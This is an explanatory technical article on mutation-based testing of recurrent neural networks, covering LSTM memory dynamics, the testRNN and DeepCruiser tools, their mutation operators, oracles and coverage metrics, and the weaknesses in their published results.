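# Mutation-based test generation for recurrent neural networks

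## What is being tested, and what counts as a failure?

Mutation-based test generation is a family of methods for finding failures in a trained neural network. A tester makes many small changes to ordinary inputs, runs the network on the results and looks for wrong outputs. In a related method with almost the same name, the tester makes small changes to the network instead, to check whether a set of tests detects them. Recurrent neural networks (RNNs) need their own versions of both methods because an RNN processes a sequence one step at a time and passes a memory from each step to the next. A change to the third word of a text can therefore alter how the network handles the thirtieth.

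The main tools for testing RNNs date from 2018 to 2021, when the usual RNN was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. *LSTM* (Greff, Srivastava and colleagues, 2015) lists handwriting recognition, speech and translation among the LSTM's successes. Transformers, which process all the words of a text together, have since replaced LSTMs in most language work. Recurrence is now used mainly as part of larger models. For example, *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* (2026) deals with the recurrent half of a 27-billion-parameter language model. Researchers also still train recurrent networks to play games and navigate mazes, as in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026).

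### How a recurrent network reads a film review

A recurrent neural network reads a review such as "This movie is not awesome" one word at a time. Its memory is a vector called the hidden state, which starts as all zeros. At step $t$, the network computes a new hidden state from the old one and the vector $x_t$ for the current word: $h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$. The function $F$ and its weights stay the same at every step. After the last word, a final layer turns the hidden state into a single score, positive for praise and negative for complaint.

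The steps in between are fairly well understood for this task. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, found that trained networks represent the sentiment so far as a position along a line in the space of hidden states. "Great" pushes the state towards one end, "horrible" pushes it towards the other, and neutral words hardly move it. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, showed that "not" instead pushes the state off the line, and that the state drifts back over the next five to ten words. While the state is off the line, the network processes words differently, so "awesome" no longer counts as praise. Word order has only a small effect on overall accuracy, though, which fell by about 4% when they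 shuffled the words of each review.

An LSTM splits the memory in two. Besides the hidden state $h_t$ it has a cell state $c_t$, which serves as the longer-term store. Write $u_t$ for the previous hidden state and the current word joined into one long vector. From $u_t$ the network computes three gates and some new material $g_t$ that it might store:

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f u_t + b_f)\\
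i_t &= \sigma(W_i u_t + b_i)\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o u_t + b_o)\\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g u_t + b_g)
\end{aligned}
$$

With these it updates first the cell state and then the hidden state:

$$
c_t = f_t * c_{t-1} + i_t * g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t * \tanh(c_t)
$$

Training determines the matrices $W$ and vectors $b$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, so each gate is a vector of fractions. The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, and $*$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The forget gate $f_t$ controls how much of the old cell state is kept (despite its name, a value of 1 keeps everything). The input gate $i_t$ controls how much new material enters the cell state. The output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the cell state passes into the hidden state, and therefore how much the final layer and the next step can use.

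According to Greff and colleagues, the first LSTMs had no forget gate. Researchers added it later so that the network could reset its memory, and in Greff and colleagues' 5,400 training runs it was one of the two most critical components. Testers have reason to monitor it, because a forget gate that closes at the wrong word erases the network's memory of earlier words.

### Why one bad step can matter later

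Suppose a misspelling slightly shifts the hidden state at one word. Near a resting point of the network, the shift $k$ words later is roughly $(J^{\text{rec}})^k$ times the original shift, where $J^{\text{rec}}$ is the matrix of derivatives of the new hidden state with respect to the old one. Each word multiplies the part of the shift along an eigenvector of that matrix by the corresponding eigenvalue $\lambda$. That part fades if $|\lambda|$ is below 1, grows if it is above 1, and lingers if it is close to 1. The time constant, $\tau = |1/\log|\lambda||$, is the number of words it takes to shrink or grow by a factor of $e$.

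Maheswaranathan and colleagues computed these time constants for an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. The slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words and the next two about 100, while the average review is about 175 words long. A shift at the first word would therefore keep about 84% of its size to the end of an average review along the slowest direction, and about 17% along the next two. This persistence is bad for robustness because the network holds its running estimate of the review's sentiment along the slowest direction.

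Short-lived errors can also cause long-lived ones. If a stray change weakens the sideways shift caused by "not" in "not awesome", that disturbance disappears within ten words. But by then the network has counted "awesome" as praise, and that error stays on the line for the rest of the review.

Whether errors actually *grow* is more doubtful. In *A recurrent neural network without chaos*, Laurent and von Brecht (2016) ran an LSTM trained on newspaper text without input, starting from two states that differed by at most $10^{-7}$ in each entry. The two runs agreed for a while and then diverged strongly. When the network received real text, even runs that started far apart converged after about 70 words. *How Chaotic Are Recurrent Neural Networks?* (2020) reports no chaotic behaviour at any stage of training in applications such as text generation, with or without input. The two papers disagree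 about networks running without input but agree about networks receiving input, which a tester always supplies.

The network's design also affects whether an error in the hidden state shrinks or grows. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, added random noise to the hidden state at step 20 of a task that tracks a permutation of three objects. A plain tanh RNN shrank the error strongly, while a network whose gate depended only on the current input amplified it. In the 27-billion-parameter model, a single 1% disturbance to the recurrent state took between 80 and 1,382 steps to fall to about a third of its original size, depending on the layer. In two of the video games in the 2026 study of game-playing networks, a disturbed hidden state could wander for a long time before settling. None of this can be predicted from the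 equations, which is a good part of the reason to test.

Test tools built for ordinary layered networks work badly on an RNN that has been "unrolled", meaning that each time step is drawn as a separate layer. *DeepStellar*, by Du, Xie and colleagues, explains why. Each layer of an ordinary network has a fixed job, but in an unrolled RNN both the number of layers and what each one handles depend on the input. "This movie is awesome" unrolls into four layers, and the fourth handles "awesome". "This movie is not awesome" unrolls into five, and the fourth handles "not". A test requirement about "layer four" therefore means something different for each review. Padding every review to the same length fixes the number of layers but does not line up the words. Long inputs also unroll into very large networks.

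### Seeds, test cases and oracles

A seed input is an ordinary input, usually with a known correct answer, that the tester changes to make new inputs. A test case is an input the tester runs to check the network, typically a seed after one or more changes. The oracle is the rule for deciding whether the output on a test case is a failure.

The best-known testing tool for LSTMs is testRNN, introduced in *testRNN* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) and described more fully in *Coverage Guided Testing for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2019). One of the networks it was tested on classifies film reviews from the IMDB website. This network takes 500 word positions, has about 213,000 trainable weights and classifies 86.2% of unseen reviews correctly. The tool's oracle counts a changed input $x'$ as a failure when it lies within a set distance of its seed $x$ and the network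 classifies the two differently. The distance is geometric for images and roughly the share of words changed for reviews, where the limit is 5%.

An adversarial example is an input that the network gets wrong after a change too small to alter the right answer. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives a formal definition that requires a human judge to give the changed input the same answer as the original. The testRNN oracle lacks this condition and uses the changed input's closeness to the original as a proxy for human judgement.

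Assuming that small changes preserve the correct answer is reasonable for images with a little noise, but it can go badly wrong for text. One of testRNN's operations on reviews deletes a word at random, and the tool is designed on the assumption that all its operations preserve meaning. Suppose "This movie is not awesome" is the only judgement in a 100-word review that otherwise recounts the plot. Deleting "not" changes 1% of the words, well within the limit, but reverses the meaning. A network that classifies both versions correctly must change its answer, which the oracle would record as a failure. A smaller problem is that the oracle compares the network's answer with its earlier answer on the seed. If the network misclassified the seed, a change that leads it to the right answer also counts as a failure, unless the tester has discarded such seeds beforehand. Both problems affect adversary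 rates, the share of test cases that the oracle counts as failures.

### Which failures are safety failures?

People in this field use "failure" to mean at least three different things, and they often present evidence of one as evidence of another.

A network can give a wrong answer on a natural, unmutated input. The IMDB network misclassifies about one in seven unseen reviews. How much these errors matter depends on the operational profile, the mix of inputs the system receives in actual use.

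A harmless change to the input can also flip a network's answer. Such a network lacks local robustness, which requires every input in a small region around a seed to get the same label. The flip may be trivial, as when a film review is relabelled from praise to complaint and nobody is harmed, or it may be alarming. The survey's examples include a medical record that a well-trained model reclassified from positive to negative after two misspellings, and a traffic light reclassified from green to red after one pixel changed.

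A network can also breach a stated safety limit by producing an output outside a set defined in advance as acceptable. In the survey's notation, for a region of inputs $\eta$ and a permitted set of outputs $\mathcal{Y}$, the requirement is $\{f(x) \mid x \in \eta\} \subseteq \mathcal{Y}$. For instance, a network that recommends drug doses might have to stay under a fixed maximum for every patient record in a given range. This check does not compare the output with a seed or an earlier answer, so a dose that is stable under small input changes still fails if it is too high.

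A failure should be called a "safety loophole" only if it breaches a stated limit, because a loophole is a way around a rule. A flip can qualify if the limit covers it. For example, if the engineers of a self-driving car specified that the system must never report a red light as green, an input that causes that error would be a loophole. Without such a limit, the flip is a robustness failure, which is worth knowing about but is weak evidence of danger by itself.

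This matters for nearly all the results reported for RNN testing tools. Huang and colleagues surveyed 202 papers and noted that all the testing approaches they covered relate to local robustness, meaning that they look for small input changes that flip the network's prediction.

### Two traditions and one word

The idea of testing software with altered inputs comes from fuzzing. Programmers had tried random inputs as early as the 1950s, according to *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026), but the name and the first systematic study came from Barton Miller at the University of Wisconsin. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025) traces the idea to a stormy night in 1988, when lightning caused noise on the phone line connecting one of its authors to the office computer, and the stray characters crashed programs. Miller's group then fed random characters to 88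 UNIX utilities. *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (Wilson, 2021) reports that 25% to 33% of them crashed. When Miller and colleagues repeated the experiment thirty years later, 9 of 74 programs still crashed or hung on Linux, 15 of 78 on FreeBSD and 12 of 76 on macOS.

Classic fuzzing generates inputs from scratch. A more modern kind alters existing inputs and keeps the ones that reach new parts of the program, an approach that testRNN later adapted. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) used both kinds to test ten Linux utilities that an AI system had written from the manuals, along with the human-written versions. The AI-written programs were typically at least as reliable, with fewer memory errors but more hangs.

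When fuzzing a conventional program, a tester can count any crash as a failure, whatever the program was supposed to do, so no separate oracle is needed. A neural network that misclassifies a review does not crash but returns a score like any other, so the tester needs another way to tell that the score is wrong.

Mutation testing instead assesses how well a test suite detects faults (Tufano, Bavota and colleagues, *DeepMutation*, 2020). It goes back to *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978), by Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward. The tester makes a small deliberate change to the program's source code, such as turning "greater than" into "greater than or equal to", and runs the existing tests on the altered copy, called the mutant. If every test gives the same result as before, the tests would have missed a real bug of that sort. According to *DeepMutation*, mutants should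 therefore resemble the faults that programmers really make. Researchers have also applied the method to neural networks. *DeepCover* (2024) describes one early set of operators that altered neurons, activation functions, biases and weights.

"Mutation" can mean changing the inputs or changing the network. Input mutation keeps the network fixed and tests it on changed inputs, so a high adversary rate indicates a problem with the network (or with the oracle). testRNN calls its method mutation-based in this sense and never alters a weight. Model mutation keeps the inputs fixed and changes the network, mainly to evaluate the inputs as a set of tests. A high killing score means that the tests distinguish most of the mutants from the original network, which is evidence that the tests are good but doesn't show whether the original network is.

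## How does changing an input produce a test case?

A changed input is useful as a test only if the tester knows what answer to expect. Mutation-based tools use the seed's label as that answer, so they must record which seed each input came from, no matter how many times it has been changed.

### The testRNN loop

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Test Metrics for Recurrent Neural Networks*, an earlier title of the fuller testRNN paper, set out the loop in eleven lines of pseudocode. The tester supplies a trained network $\varphi$, some seeds, a mutation function $m$ and a distance limit $r$. The tool puts the seeds in a pool and records each one as its own original. It then repeats five steps:

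1. Pick an input $x$ from the pool.
2. Mutate it to get $x' = m(x)$.
3. Add $x'$ to the pool, where a later round may pick it and mutate it again.
4. Copy the record of the original seed: $\text{orig}(x') = \text{orig}(x)$.
5. Apply the oracle. If $\lVert \text{orig}(x) - x' \rVert_2 \le r$ and the network's answer has changed, store $x'$ as a failure.

The loop ends when the tests reach a target level of coverage, a measure of how much of the network's internal behaviour they have exercised. In the first testRNN paper, Huang and colleagues also let the user stop after a set number of test cases. When choosing inputs in step 1, the tool favours those that came close to triggering some behaviour the tests have not yet covered, and those likely to cause errors.

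Every mutated input enters the pool, however far it has drifted from its seed. An input beyond the limit cannot count as a failure, but it still counts as a test case, so it lowers the adversary rate. *DeepCruiser* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2018) describes a more selective loop for testing speech recognition. The tool moves failed recordings to a separate list and mutates a recording further only if it passed the oracle and increased coverage.

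Step 5 measures distance from the original seed because small changes add up. If the limit applied only to the latest change, an input could move a distance $r$ each round and end up as far as $kr$ from its seed after $k$ rounds. In text, altering a random 5% of the words each round would change about half of them after 14 rounds. Only the seed has been labelled, so closeness to it is the only reason to trust the expected answer.

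The tool in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Sui, 2026) enforces the limit before running the network. It keeps an untouched copy of each seed and pulls every mutated input back into the permitted region around the seed. Inputs therefore stay within the limit after any number of mutations, and the tool wastes no runs on out-of-range inputs.

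### What the tools change

For images, testRNN adds Gaussian noise (small random amounts drawn from a bell curve) to the pixels and keeps the results within the valid range. Its image network processes a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels one row at a time, as a sequence of 28 steps. For video, the tool adds the noise to the original frames. VGG16, an ordinary image network, then turns each frame into a list of features, which the LSTM processes. A changed answer on a video may therefore come from a weakness in VGG16 rather than in the LSTM.

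The first testRNN paper had a different image operator. The tool used the network's gradient to find which pixel changes would alter the output most, then made those changes with a randomly chosen step size and number of steps. This method was called mutation, but it is gradient-based search, so results from that version do not show what can be found with random noise.

Words need other operators, because adding noise to a word does not give another word. testRNN borrows four from EDA, a toolkit built to create extra training examples for text classifiers:

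- Synonym replacement exchanges a word for one with a similar meaning.
- Random insertion adds a synonym of some word in the text at a random place.
- Random swap exchanges the positions of two words.
- Random deletion removes words.

Take the 100-word film review whose only judgement is "This movie is not awesome", which a person has labelled a complaint. Suppose the loop mutates it three times in a row:

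| Operator | Result | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (the seed) | This movie is not awesome | Complaint |
| Synonym replacement | This film is not awesome | Complaint |
| Random swap | This film not is awesome | Complaint, clumsily put |
| Random deletion | This film is awesome | Praise |

The final version differs from the seed by one replaced word and one missing word. These changes affect 2% of the review, within testRNN's limit of 5%.

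Deleting a word can obviously change a sentence's meaning, but replacing it with a synonym can too. WordNet, the lexical database where EDA gets its synonyms, groups "awesome" with "awful" because both can describe something that inspires awe. Swapping them would turn "This movie is not awesome" into "This movie is not awful", which is a more favorable review.

The operator for molecules is much safer because it changes how a molecule is written without changing the molecule itself. A SMILES string represents a molecule as text, and most molecules have several valid strings. For example, CCO and OCC are both ethanol. One of testRNN's networks reads these strings and predicts lipophilicity, which is how readily a molecule dissolves in fat compared with water. To mutate a string, the tool uses the chemistry package RDKit to convert it into a list of atoms and bonds, shuffles the order of the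 atoms and converts the list back into a string.

For speech, DeepCruiser imitates what happens to recordings in ordinary use. It can change the volume, speed or pitch, filter out high or low frequencies, or add white noise. Two other operators, which trim silence from the ends and even out loud and quiet passages, should hardly affect what a listener hears.

For DeepCruiser, Du and colleagues restricted how operators combine and chose a range for each operator that should leave the words intelligible, but they set no distance limit. Along any chain from a seed, the tool may make one change to volume, one to speed and one to clearness. After slowing a recording down, for example, it may add background noise, but it may not slow the recording again or raise its pitch. A recording therefore goes through at most five changes, including the two nearly inaudible ones. Counting changes is a cruder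 way to control drift than measuring distance, but it makes sense for sound, because speeding up a recording by 5% alters almost every number in the audio file while a listener may barely notice.

### Flipped labels and false alarms

testRNN's main oracle, which combines a distance limit with a changed label, raises a false alarm when a network responds correctly to the loss of "not". It also misses real errors: a network that answers "complaint" every time is wrong about "This film is awesome", yet it passes.

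A stricter limit cannot fix this. Deleting "not" from the original review changes only one word, so any limit strict enough to exclude that deletion would exclude every other change too.

Checking that the mutated input looks realistic does not catch a change in meaning either. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes such a check in DeepConcolic, a related tool for networks without recurrence. After applying the distance limit, DeepConcolic can reject inputs that look too unlike a sample of the training data. The check is useful for data such as phone sensor readings, where an arbitrary combination of values may be physically impossible. But "This film is awesome" is a realistic sentence whose only fault as a test case is that it no longer means what the seed meant.

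A better remedy is to stop the operators from changing negations and words that express judgement. The tester could also ask people to reread a random sample of the recorded failures to estimate how many are false.

The oracle is more reliable for images, since faint noise does not turn a 3 into an 8. Even for images, the result depends on which two answers the tool compares, and Huang and colleagues describe the comparison in two different ways. In the text of their paper, they compare the answer on the mutated input with the answer on the labelled sample at the centre of the permitted region. In their pseudocode, they compare it with the answer on $x$, the input picked in step 1, which may itself be mutated.

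Suppose noise changes the network's answer on a handwritten 3 from 3 to 8, and a little more noise changes it back to 3. The rule in the pseudocode counts the second change as a failure even though the final answer is right. If the answer stays at 8 instead, the same rule misses the error because the answer hasn't changed. The rule in the text handles both cases correctly. Berthier and colleagues, who include several of testRNN's developers, give an even stricter version, in which the network must be known to classify the reference input correctly. That would also remove false alarms from misclassified seeds. It is unclear from the three descriptions which rule produced the published results.

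### Oracles without a class label

A metamorphic relation is a rule about how the outputs on two related inputs should compare. It lets a tester find errors without knowing the right answer for either input. For molecules, the rule is that two spellings of the same molecule should get the same prediction. If the network predicts clearly different values for CCO and OCC, at least one prediction is wrong. No one has to judge how similar the two inputs are, so testRNN sets no distance limit for molecules.

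This is the best-founded oracle in the tool, but Huang and colleagues do not state how far two outputs must differ to count as a failure. They write that failure here depends entirely on the classification, but the lipophilicity network outputs a number, not a class. Two spellings of the same molecule will almost always give slightly different numbers, so a strict test for equality would flag nearly every pair. Fewer than half of the generated strings counted as failures, which suggests that the tool applies some tolerance. The network's root-mean-square error on unseen molecules is about 0.63, so a difference of 0.01 between two spellings would be trivial, while a difference of 1 would be a serious inconsistency.

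The relation also misses some errors, because a network can give the same wrong answer for both spellings. An inconsistency may have no practical effect if the surrounding software always converts molecules to one standard spelling first.

Speech recognition needs something else again, because the output is a whole sentence and small slips are normal. DeepCruiser uses the word error rate,

$$
\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N},
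$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words in the transcript and $N$ is the number of words in the correct one. The tool counts a recording as a failure when this rate, or the equivalent rate for characters, exceeds a threshold.

Du and colleagues do not give the threshold. The system they tested, Mozilla's DeepSpeech 0.3.0, already gets about 11% of words wrong on a standard set of clean recordings, so a threshold near that level would flag many ordinary errors as defects. Word error rate also doesn't measure how much an error matters. If someone says "turn the kitchen light off", the transcripts "turn a kitchen light off" and "turn the kitchen light on" both have a word error rate of 20%, but only the second reverses the command.

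False alarms arise here when a change makes the speech hard for people to understand too. Du and colleagues acknowledge this risk, especially for recordings that were already quiet or noisy, and they checked by hand that their 100 seeds were clear. For one experiment, they chose only seeds that the system transcribed perfectly, so any error in a mutated recording must come from the change. Despite these precautions, they don't describe a listening test on the thousands of recordings made from those seeds, and a clear seed can still become unintelligible after a filter, a change of speed and a layer of noise.

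### How small were testRNN's changes?

Readers need to know the unit of a distance limit to interpret it. Huang and colleagues set one limit for each network and also report the average size of the changes among the failures, but the two sets of numbers are inconsistent. In the table, "targeted" means mutation that keeps the candidates closest to meeting an unmet test condition.

| Network | Stated limit | Average change, random mutation | Average change, targeted mutation |
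|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.01 | 1.180 | 1.497 |
| Film reviews | 0.05 | 0.136 | 0.103 |
| Video | 0.1 | 1.031 | 1.251 |

Every average exceeds its limit, although by definition no failure should. For digits the gap is a factor of more than 100.

The paper describes the image limit as a Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixels. Taken literally, this definition means that a distance of 0.01 spread evenly over 784 pixels would change each pixel by less than a tenth of a grey level out of 255. This would be invisible and would disappear when the image was saved in an ordinary file format. An average distance of 1.18 corresponds to about 11 grey levels per pixel, which is faint but visible noise. Elsewhere in the paper, the average change for testRNN's failures on the digit network is 0.006, which is below the limit but roughly 200 times smaller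 than the figures in the table.

The most likely explanation is that the paper mixes two scales. For example, if the limit of 0.01 were a mean *squared* change per pixel, it would equal a Euclidean distance of 2.8, and the averages of 1.18 and 1.50 would fall within it. This guess fits these numbers, but nothing in the paper confirms it.

The film reviews have a different problem. Their 5% limit is a setting in EDA for roughly what share of the words each application of an operator changes, not a limit on the total distance from the seed. If the tool mutates a review two or three times at this setting, the total change could easily reach the reported averages of 10% to 14%. In that case, the protection against drift in step 5 did not work for text, and many of the recorded failures came from reviews that had changed by more than the stated limit.

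These discrepancies do not invalidate the failures, but they leave unclear how small a change was enough to cause one, which is what a robustness test is meant to measure. In the first testRNN paper, Huang and colleagues reported results in a better way, by plotting the number of failures against the size of the limit. They suggested comparing networks by the area under the curve. If the unit were stated, a reader could use such a plot to choose a limit that suits the application.

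### Running the loop in batches

The basic loop tests one input at a time. In the tutorial by Berthier and colleagues, testRNN took under ten minutes to generate 10,000 test cases, or at least 17 a second, for a network that classifies pictures of clothing. Graphics processors can be much faster because they can run hundreds of inputs through a network together in little more time than one input takes.

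Zhang and Sui rebuilt the loop around this fact. Their tool handles a batch of specifications together, each consisting of a seed, the range within which every pixel may vary and the class that the network must keep predicting. In each round the tool:

1. draws a batch of inputs from the pool, favouring those that earlier increased coverage or broke a specification;
2. applies one kind of mutation to the whole batch;
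3. pulls each result back into its own permitted range;
4. runs the network once on the whole batch, with the specification checks built in as extra layers;
5. returns to the pool any input that increased coverage or broke its specification.

The tool also scales each change to the pixel's permitted range. With a scale factor of 0.1, for example, each step is a tenth of the difference between the pixel's lowest and highest permitted values.

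Zhang and Sui compared this version with a one-at-a-time loop on six image classifiers with 0.9 to 3.8 million weights. Three of the networks recognise traffic signs, and the others classify small photographs from the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet collections. A violation is an input within the permitted range that the network misclassifies.

| Images | Inputs per second, one at a time | Inputs per second, batched | Violations, one at a time | Violations, batched |
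|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 79.6 | 417.9 | 19,229 | 75,208 |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.2 | 524.0 | 14,562 | 61,527 |
| TinyImageNet | 10.9 | 430.7 | 16,890 | 25,274 |

The batched loop was 5 to 40 times as fast and found 1.5 to 4 times as many violations, even though it had 60 seconds for a whole batch of specifications and the one-at-a-time loop had 60 seconds for each specification. Nearly all the gain came from batching. Giving each pixel its own step size instead of one shared size made little difference at the default settings, but it raised the number of violations found on TinyImageNet by 27% to 38% when the steps were very small.

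The 75,208 violations may represent a much smaller number of distinct weaknesses. If each of the three traffic-sign networks had its own 60-second run, the tool generated about 75,200 inputs at 417.9 a second, so nearly all of them must have been violations. That is plausible, since the tool strongly favours inputs that have already broken a specification, and small changes to such inputs usually break it again. To guard against this kind of inflation, testRNN also counts how many different seeds led to failures.

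Two features of the experiment limit the comparison with earlier tools. Zhang and Sui reconstructed the one-at-a-time loop themselves, based on the approach in DeepHunter, a tool with no official open-source version. Their own tool also chooses gradient-based steps half the time, so the results do not measure random mutation alone.

None of the six networks was recurrent. An RNN would probably gain from batching too, since it can process hundreds of reviews together at each step, but a 500-word review would still take 500 steps. Adding noise to images and video would fit the batched design with little change. Deleting words or respelling molecules would not, because those operators edit strings rather than add numbers to an array. A tester could still edit the reviews one by one and then run the network on them as a batch.

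## How is the search steered through the network's memory?

A coverage metric shows a tester whether the latest test made the network do anything new, which random mutation alone does not. The metric is a list of internal behaviours, called test conditions, and the coverage rate is the share of those conditions that at least one test has triggered. A tool can keep the inputs that raise this rate, as DeepStellar does, or it can pick one unmet condition and repeatedly mutate and select inputs that come closer to meeting it, as testRNN does. Both approaches depend heavily on which conditions are listed. If the conditions are too easy, the search soon runs out of targets, and if some are impossible, time spent on them is wasted.

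### Why counting active neurons says little about an RNN

The oldest coverage metric for neural networks is neuron coverage, introduced in *DeepXplore* (2017). A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold $\theta$ on at least one test in the set $T$:

$$
\text{NC}(T) = \frac{|\{n : \text{out}(n,x) > \theta \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}
$$

Here $N$ is the set of all neurons. The paper's formula has "for all $x$", which would count only the neurons that are active on every test, but the definition in the text fits "for some". In the paper's small example, a photograph of a red car activates five of the eight neurons, so coverage is 62.5%. The idea comes from statement coverage in ordinary software testing, where tests cannot reveal a bug in a line of code they never run. According to the survey by Huang and colleagues, neuron coverage works best for networks of ReLU neurons.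 These output zero unless their combined input is positive, so "active" has an obvious meaning.

It is not clear what counts as a neuron in an LSTM, so to try the metric on the testRNN networks, Huang and colleagues treated each entry of the hidden state as a neuron and set the threshold at zero. They then generated thousands of tests from seeds of a single class. Coverage reached 93% for handwritten digits, 81% for molecules, and 100% for both film reviews and videos. With seeds from several classes, it reached 100% on all four networks. A tester who had tried only variations on a single digit would therefore have seen 93% coverage and might have concluded that testing was nearly complete.

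Recurrence probably explains much of this. Every entry of the hidden state lies between −1 and 1 and takes a new value at every step. Huang and colleagues do not say how they treated repeated steps, but if one positive value at any step is enough, a review that fills 500 positions gives each entry 500 chances to be positive.

A higher threshold does not solve the problem. Huang and colleagues also tried a stricter metric that counts only values above 0.7. Coverage on the digit network rose as expected, from 44% with one class to 80% with ten. On the film-review network it stayed at 1% whichever seeds they used, because that network's hidden-state values stay within a narrow range. Changing the threshold also does not make the metric account for time, so a memory that builds up early and fades late can cover exactly the same neurons as one that does the reverse.

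### Three measurements of memory

The metrics in testRNN reduce the network's internal vectors to a few numbers per step, which can be followed through time. For the hidden state $h_t$, let $p_t$ be the sum of its positive entries and $n_t$ the sum of its negative entries. The tool computes $m_t = |p_t + n_t|$, a rough measure of how much the short-term memory holds. For the forget gate $f_t$, it computes the average of the entries, $r_t$, which gives the share of the old cell state that survives the step. Huang and colleagues define their metrics for any gate or state, but these are the quantities they used in their experiments.

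**Boundary coverage** is about extreme values. The tool first rescales $r_t$ so that the lowest value seen in the training data becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The test condition for step $t$ is then

$$
\frac{r_t - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}} \ge 0.8 .
$$

If the average forget gate ranged from 0.5 to 0.9 in training, for example, a test would have to push it to at least 0.82. Each step that the tester chooses to monitor has one such condition. For the digit network, Huang and colleagues monitored rows 4 to 24, since the rest of the image is usually blank. That makes 21 conditions, so meeting one raises coverage by nearly five percentage points.

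The general definition also allows conditions for very low values, but the published settings give only the upper threshold. The experiments therefore checked for moments when the network kept nearly everything in memory, but not for a forget gate that closes at the wrong word, which seems at least as likely to cause a mistake.

**Step-wise coverage** picks out sudden changes in the hidden state. The size of the change at step $t$ is

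$$
d_t = |p_t - p_{t-1}| + |n_t - n_{t-1}|,
$$

and the condition is that $d_t$, rescaled in the same way, is at least 0.6. In a film review, Huang and colleagues found larger changes at "like", "horrible" and "fun" than at "movie", "really" and "had". This agrees with what Maheswaranathan and colleagues found by other means.

The formula can miss changes in the hidden state because it adds up the entries before comparing them. For example, if two entries change from (0.8, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.8), the memory holds something quite different, but the positive sum is still 0.9, so $d_t$ is zero.

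**Temporal coverage** describes the shape of the whole memory curve. The tool borrows a method for summarising time series called symbolic aggregate approximation:

1. Take the curve of $m_t$ over the monitored steps.
2. Cut it into $w$ segments of equal length and average each one.
3. Standardise the averages, using the mean and standard deviation from the training data.
4. Replace each average with a letter for the range it falls in.

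With three letters, $a$ stands for low, $b$ for medium and $c$ for high. If the standardised averages follow a bell curve, boundaries at −0.43 and 0.43 make the letters equally common. Each possible string of letters is one test condition. Huang and colleagues used five segments and three letters, which gives $3^5 = 243$ test conditions.

Averaging keeps the number of patterns manageable. If each of the 21 monitored rows of a digit had its own letter, there would be $3^{21}$ patterns, or about 10.5 billion. But it also hides short events. For film reviews, Huang and colleagues monitored positions 400 to 500, so each segment covers about 20 words. The disturbance from "not" lasts ten words at most and could largely disappear in the average.

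The choice of $m_t$ loses information too. The sum of the hidden state's entries need not track the direction along which a network stores its running estimate of a review's sentiment. Taking the absolute value also gives sums of +2 and −2 the same score. In the first testRNN paper, Huang and colleagues handled this better by coding the positive and negative sums as two separate sequences.

A more serious difficulty for text is that boundary and step-wise conditions belong to fixed positions. Row 12 of a digit image is always near the middle of the digit, so a large change there has a consistent meaning, whereas position 450 of a review can hold any word. Huang and colleagues counted how often 2,000 tests met each condition. They found that the digit network gradually discarded the blank rows at the top, changed its memory strongly once the digit began and hardly updated it near the bottom.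 The review network showed no pattern, which they attributed to important words appearing anywhere in a review. If so, a strong word at position 450 and one at position 451 are much the same behaviour, and the metric counts it about a hundred times. Du and colleagues' complaint about unrolled networks also applies here.

### Is temporal coverage stronger than the others?

Huang and colleagues call metric A weaker than metric B if every set of tests has a coverage rate at least as high on A as on B. They state that boundary and step-wise coverage are both weaker than temporal coverage. If that were right, a tester could measure only temporal coverage and treat its rate as a minimum for the other two.

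Their own results contradict this. These are the coverage rates for the tests that they generated from a single class of seeds:

| Network | Boundary | Step-wise | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10% | 43% | 38% |
| Film reviews | 23% | 45% | 24% |
| Molecules | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Video | 0% | 0% | 16% |

Boundary coverage is lower than temporal coverage on all four networks, and step-wise coverage is lower on two. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues generated tests for a digit network until temporal coverage reached 90%, but boundary coverage was then only 48%.

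They anticipate the objection, writing that the ranking assumes "ideal parameter settings" and need not hold for the settings in their experiments. They don't say what the ideal settings are, but a reader can work some of them out.

A set of tests that produces every temporal pattern would also meet every boundary condition if three requirements were met. First, both metrics would have to follow the same quantity. In the experiments, boundary coverage follows the forget gate while temporal coverage follows the hidden state, and the shape of one curve does not determine the height of the other. Second, each step would need its own letter, because a one-step peak can vanish in a segment average. Third, the range for the letter $c$ would have to start at or above the boundary threshold. The tests would then meet the boundary condition at every step, since for each step some pattern has a $c$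 there. Temporal patterns can also guarantee the large steps that step-wise coverage looks for. A pattern with $a$ followed directly by $c$ requires a jump of at least 0.86 standard deviations in $m_t$, and $d_t$ is never smaller than the change in $m_t$, so the pattern guarantees a large step if the step-wise threshold is no higher than that jump.

Even then, this only shows that *complete* temporal coverage implies complete coverage of the others. The definition has to hold for every set of tests, and it still fails when temporal coverage is partial. For example, a single test whose memory curve stays in the middle range throughout covers one temporal pattern, $bbb\ldots b$, but no boundary condition.

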